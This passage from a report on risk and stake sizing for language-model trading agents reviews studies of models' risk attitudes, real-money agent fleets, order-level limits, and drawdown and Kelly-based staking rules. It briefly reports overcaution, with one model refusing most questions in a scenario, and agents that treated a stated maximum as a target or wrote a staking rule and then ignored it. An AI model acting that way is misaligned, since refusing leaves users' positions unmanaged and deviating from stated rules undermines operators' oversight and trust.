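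The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues compared models across different tasks, but didn't test whether a model's attitude to risk changes with the amount at stake. Models can all become more cautious as the stakes rise and still rank in the same order. This is roughly what happened in the dollar gambles. Of the four models whose attitude changed, GPT-5.6 Sol was the boldest and Sonnet 5 the most cautious at both $10 and $10 million.

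Some real disagreement remains. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally bold when playing for themselves but differed greatly when playing for a person, so the ranking of models by boldness can depend on the situation. The studies also used different models, and Sun and colleagues mostly tested ones that were a generation older.

An agent with a stable attitude to risk can still make inconsistent decisions if its estimates of the risk vary. In the drone task, Qwen3-Max nearly always made the same decision at a given level of perceived danger. But when it rated the same situation repeatedly, its danger ratings had a standard deviation of about half their average. A trading agent with this problem could stake very different amounts on the same trade, so the tester should repeat identical situations and record both the agent's estimate of the risk and its stake.

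Some models may refuse to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In one scenario about how much independence an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A tester should count refusals as results, because a trading agent that refuses to answer may leave a losing position open.

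A ranking from small tests can help an operator choose which models to examine further, but it doesn't show how much any of them will stake from a larger account. Before increasing an account from $1,000 to $100,000, the operator should rerun the simulation with $100,000 in the prompt, the real minimum order size, and a clear statement of whose money it is. The larger test need not cost more, because the money is simulated.

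## Limiting stakes and changing them after results

Once an agent handles real money, its operator needs limits that hold even when the agent reasons badly, and a rule for changing the stake as results come in. Evidence from two large fleets of trading agents suggests that a limit written into the prompt is not enough.

### What set the size of the bets

Barton and colleagues followed two fleets of trading agents between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 users funded accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency, and their agents traded twelve speculative tokens for 21 days. In the second, 500 to 600 agents traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price with no expiry date. Most of these agents traded at live prices with $10,000 of simulated money, while a few users traded with up to $2,000 of real money. The simulation liquidated positions about twice as late as the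 real exchange would have, so real accounts would have had more liquidations.

In the second fleet, leverage depended mainly on users' settings. To check whether agents took less of it in volatile markets, Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the volatility of the asset's price over the previous 24 hours:

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return | Leverage for equal risk |
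|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% | 5.0 |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% | 3.1 |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% | 1.3 |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% | 0.9 |

Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the wildest group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. A typical hourly move therefore changed the money behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.8% in the wildest. The last column shows the leverage that would have kept this change at 1.5% in every group.

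Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy and had their trade-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all the others. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting were liquidated. This is a correlation, and users who chose the highest frequency may also have made other risky choices, so turning down the slider might not remove the danger.

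The developers also tried to make agents more careful by telling them to work out, before each trade, how far the price was from the level that would trigger liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance more often when they already meant to trade aggressively, so stating it probably didn't cause the liquidations. But agents chose positions of the same size whether they stated it or not, so the instruction didn't limit their stakes.

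Barton and colleagues describe only one of their results as cleanly causal, and it concerns which assets the agents picked. The agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained the most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market state but not on the list.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) also reports experiments from before the first fleet's launch that compared prompts on the same recorded market situations. Moving a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. In another test, some agents treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to get back to it. A maximum stake written into a prompt could therefore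 raise an agent's usual stake.

The researchers built both systems. They concluded that the software around a model matters more than the model itself, which supports the kind of product they make. The raw records of the second fleet are also private. Even so, their results are a good reason to put limits where the agent cannot reinterpret them.

### Limits at the point where orders are placed

In the first fleet, the sliders only changed the prompt, but a separate program checked every order. It rejected any trade at too poor a price and any trade above the user's maximum size, which could be anywhere from 5% to 100% of the account. The agents had no permission to withdraw money or change these settings.

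Many trading systems lack such a check. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined the documentation and code of 26 agent systems for trading options. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model before the order went through, and only 4 enforced a maximum loss.

A limit on order size doesn't necessarily limit the loss. Suppose an agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It receives $1 per share for the pair, so it can lose at most $400. If it leaves out the second contract, it can lose up to $9,900, even though it has sold the same number of contracts. The program that checks orders should therefore calculate the worst loss of the whole position.

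Limits also have to cover several positions at once, because an agent can stay within its limit on every trade and still bet everything on one event. The agent that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built for prediction markets has five checks outside the prompt:

- a maximum stake per trade
- a maximum for all open trades together
- a maximum for trades that depend on the same event
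- an automatic exit from any position that has lost a set share of its cost
- a halt on new trades after a set drawdown

The researchers replayed archived forecasts under different staking rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that showed an edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking in proportion to the estimated edge, without any checks, lost 55.5%, because the largest bets were on confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Adding the checks and other filters to the $10 bets reduced the loss to 4.7%, and then replacing the $10 bets with quarter-Kelly stakes produced a gain of 15.9%. With only 42 trades, that gain could easily be luck. The 55.5% loss is clearer evidence that it is risky to trust the agent's own estimate of its edge.

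A hard limit on stakes slows growth when the agent is right. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six language models each traded $10,000 of real money on the prediction market Kalshi, and the system stopped them from putting more than 15% of their account into one market. The researchers acknowledge that this limit penalises a model that correctly sees a 90% chance in a contract priced at 60 cents. The Kelly stake for that contract is 75% of the bankroll, and staking 15% instead gives only about 31% as much growth. But if the true chance is 70%, a stake of 75% shrinks the typical bankroll by about 12% per bet, while a stake of 15% still makes it grow by nearly 2%.

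All six models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi over the 57 days. The cap stopped any of them from losing everything on one bet, but it couldn't prevent a long series of small losses. Preventing those requires a drawdown limit or a rule that lowers the stake.

An automatic exit can limit the loss on a position the agent has already opened. Barton and colleagues recalculated the returns on their closed positions as if each had an automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average return improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoided liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

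The exits also have to be in place. Over one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective exit. The system should send the opening order and the exit together, and cancel both if either fails. Even then, a price can jump past the exit level, so the stake should be small enough for the agent to survive the resulting loss.

### A stake tied to the peak

An agent that raises its stake at every new high but never lowers it after losses will eventually be ruined, even if it has an edge, as the earlier example with a stake of a tenth of the bankroll showed. With a larger stake, ruin comes much sooner.

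Suppose an agent wins 60% of its even-money bets and always stakes 20% of its highest bankroll so far. With a peak of 100, it stakes 20 on every bet until it reaches 120, then 24 until it reaches 144. At each new peak its bankroll equals five stakes, so five straight losses would leave it with nothing. The chance of five straight losses from any new peak is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

The agent can also go broke through a longer mixture of wins and losses, which brings its total chance of going broke before it reaches the next peak to 4.8%. About half of such agents go broke within 50 bets, or within about 600 if they stake a tenth of the peak. An agent that stakes 20% of its current bankroll makes the same first bet, but it still has 33 after five straight losses.

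The dangerous rule can look excellent in the results. Under it, each new peak is 20% higher than the last, so the half of the agents that reach 14 new peaks have nearly 13 times their starting money. A typical agent that instead stakes 20% of its current bankroll has less than three times its starting money after 50 bets. A tuner who looked only at the agents still running would choose the dangerous rule, even though it eventually ruins every agent that uses it.

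### Staking a share of the current bankroll

The simplest safe alternative is to recalculate the stake from the current bankroll before every bet, so that it falls after losses just as it rises after gains. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether a result was luck.

Staking a fixed share of its money slows an agent's recovery from losses. An agent that stakes 20% of its current money on each of ten even-money bets, and wins five and loses five in any order, ends with 82% of its starting money. One that always stakes the same dollar amount ends where it began. A shrinking stake may also fall below the smallest order the market accepts. The rule keeps the same share even if the agent has lost its edge or the market has become more dangerous.

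### Scaling the stake to volatility

A volatility rule would have lowered the second fleet's leverage in wild markets. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), which tests a strategy for trading gold futures, uses this formula:

exposure = target volatility ÷ forecast volatility, up to a fixed limit

The target there is 15% a year and the limit is 2. The strategy holds a position worth half its money if the forecast is 30%, and borrows to hold one and a half times its money if the forecast is 10%.

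This keeps the size of typical swings roughly constant, but it doesn't always give the Kelly stake. If volatility doubles and the expected return stays the same, the Kelly stake for a small edge drops to about a quarter of its previous size, while this formula only halves the position.

Frequent adjustment can be expensive. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) applied two versions of the idea to a fund that tracks large American companies. Simply holding the fund led to a maximum drawdown of 55.3%. The basic version reduced this to 38.6%, with position changes that added up to 93% of the portfolio. The version that kept correcting its own errors reduced it only slightly further, to 37.1%, with position changes that added up to 1,105%, almost twelve times as much trading.

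The benefit for returns is less certain. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) cites Cederburg and colleagues, who found that portfolios managed this way generally lose their advantage when investors use them in real time.

Past volatility is also a poor guide to losses that haven't happened. If an agent takes the gamble that wins 2 or loses 98 and hasn't yet lost, the formula will raise its stake to the limit. A volatility rule therefore needs a separate limit based on the worst possible loss.

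### Cutting the stake after a drawdown

An operator may want a guarantee that the bankroll never falls more than, say, 20% below its peak. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, proves what this requires. The cushion is the amount by which the bankroll exceeds the lowest permitted level:

cushion = bankroll − (1 − drawdown limit) × peak

The guarantee holds if and only if no trade can lose more than the cushion, including costs. With a peak of 100 and a limit of 20%, the floor is 80 and the cushion starts at 20. An agent that stakes a quarter of its cushion on even-money bets starts with a stake of 5. After five straight losses, it has about 84.7 left and its next stake is about 1.2.

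An agent that stakes a constant share of its bankroll can offer the same guarantee only if the share is tiny, because the guarantee must hold even if the agent loses every bet. For 100 even-money bets and a limit of 20%, the share can be at most 0.22%. Hsieh proves that the best cushion rule has an expected return at least as high as that of any constant share that meets the same limit.

The guarantee depends on knowing the worst possible loss. In his numerical test, Hsieh takes this figure from daily prices of a share fund and a bond fund since 2015, so a worse day than any in that period could break the limit.

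An agent that follows a cushion rule also recovers slowly. If the agent in the example wins 60% of its bets, it typically needs about 76 more bets to return to its peak after the five losses. An agent that always stakes 5% of its bankroll falls further, to 77.4, but typically needs only about 29 bets to recover.

In the worst case, the agent practically stops trading after a loss that turns out to be harmless. In *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, Hsieh (2023) tested a 10% drawdown limit on a fund of global shares from January 2020 to September 2022. The rule used up the allowed drawdown and ended with a loss of 8.4%. An investor who held the fund throughout had a drawdown of 34.2% but ended with a gain of 10.6%.

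Hsieh then restarted the rule with smaller stakes whenever it came close to the limit, and it gained 21.0%. That result comes from a single market history with a quick recovery. Each restart sets a new, lower floor. If the agent restarts after a 9% drawdown and then loses another 10%, it is 18% below its original peak, so the original limit no longer caps its total loss.

A drawdown is also weak evidence that an agent has lost its edge. An agent that wins 50% of its bets is only about 1.7 times as likely to win exactly eight out of 20 as one that wins 55%. The better reason to cut the stake is that the agent has less money left to lose before it has to stop.

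Code, rather than the language model, should reduce the stakes, because the model may overreact to a warning. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) found that false risk reports could make models too cautious in trading simulations.

### Raising the stake on fresh evidence

To avoid rewarding luck, the tuner can raise the stake only when a lower bound on the agent's edge supports the increase. The bound is calculated from results that were not used to choose the agent or to decide any earlier increase. Otherwise one lucky run could lead to several increases.

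The tuner should also fix the review dates in advance. Barton and colleagues describe checking one of their results repeatedly as data came in. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then 0.0277. Someone free to stop at any time could have stopped when the effect looked convincing.

The review should also allow for trades that depend on the same market movements. In the second fleet, treating trades from the same day as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too small. To get margins that small, a tuner would need about six times as many trades.

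This rule's main drawback is delay, during which the agent's edge may disappear. An agent with a true win rate of 55% on even-money trades needs about 620 independent trades to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it wins more than half.

### A schedule for one agent

The following schedule combines these rules for an agent with $10,000 that makes independent even-money trades and can lose no more than its stake on each. The thresholds are illustrative, and an operator should recalculate them for the agent's actual payoffs and costs.

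| Part of the schedule | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Starting stake | 0.5% of the current bankroll, or $50 at first |
| Review interval | Every 200 completed trades, counting only those trades |
| Increase | Double the percentage if the agent won at least 114 of the 200, up to a maximum of 2% |
| Cut at a review | Halve the percentage if the agent won fewer than 100 |
| Cut between reviews | Halve the percentage once if the bankroll falls 10% below its peak |
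| Stopping point | Stop if the bankroll falls 20% below its peak, if any trade loses more than its stake, or if none of the first ten reviews supports an increase |

Winning 114 of 200 trades is a win rate of 57%, with a lower bound of about 51.2%. Even at that lower bound, the edge would be about 2.5%, enough to justify the maximum stake of 2%.

These are the approximate chances of each result, leaving out cuts and stops caused by drawdowns:

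| True win rate | Increase at a given review | Cut at a given review | No increase in ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 47% | 75% |
| 55% | 31% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 83% | 0.2% | practically zero |

An agent with no edge still has about a 25% chance of at least one undeserved stake increase in ten reviews. That mistake costs little, because at a stake of 1% the agent's typical bankroll shrinks by only about 1% over the next 200 trades, before fees.

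The schedule costs an agent with a real edge much more. An agent that wins 55% of its trades waits about 650 trades on average for its first increase. Its bankroll typically grows by 37% in that time, whereas half Kelly, a stake of 5%, would typically have multiplied it by more than eleven. But an agent with no edge typically loses 56% of its bankroll over 650 trades at a 5% stake, compared with less than 1% at the starting stake. An operator with good independent evidence of an edge could reasonably start with a higher stake.

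The cut at a 10% drawdown will also penalise good agents. An agent that wins 55% of its trades and has just raised its stake to 2% has about a 39% chance of eventually falling 10% below its starting point at that stake. If it kept staking 2% after that fall, its overall chance of eventually falling 20% below the same point would be about 13%. Halving the stake to 1% after the 10% fall and keeping it there reduces that chance to about 4%.

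A program outside the agent should calculate the stake and apply it to every order, because agents in the KellyBench betting test sometimes wrote a staking rule and then didn't use it. The program should also keep the total staked on all open trades below the amount the agent can lose before reaching the 20% floor, so that it stays above the floor even if every trade loses at once.

If the operator changes the model or the prompt, the agent should go back to 0.5% and start a new record, because the old results describe a different agent. After a stop, the agent should resume only if a person has found a reason to continue that doesn't depend on the hope of winning back the loss, and it should again start at 0.5% with a new record. The floor should stay where it was unless the owner explicitly agrees to risk more money.
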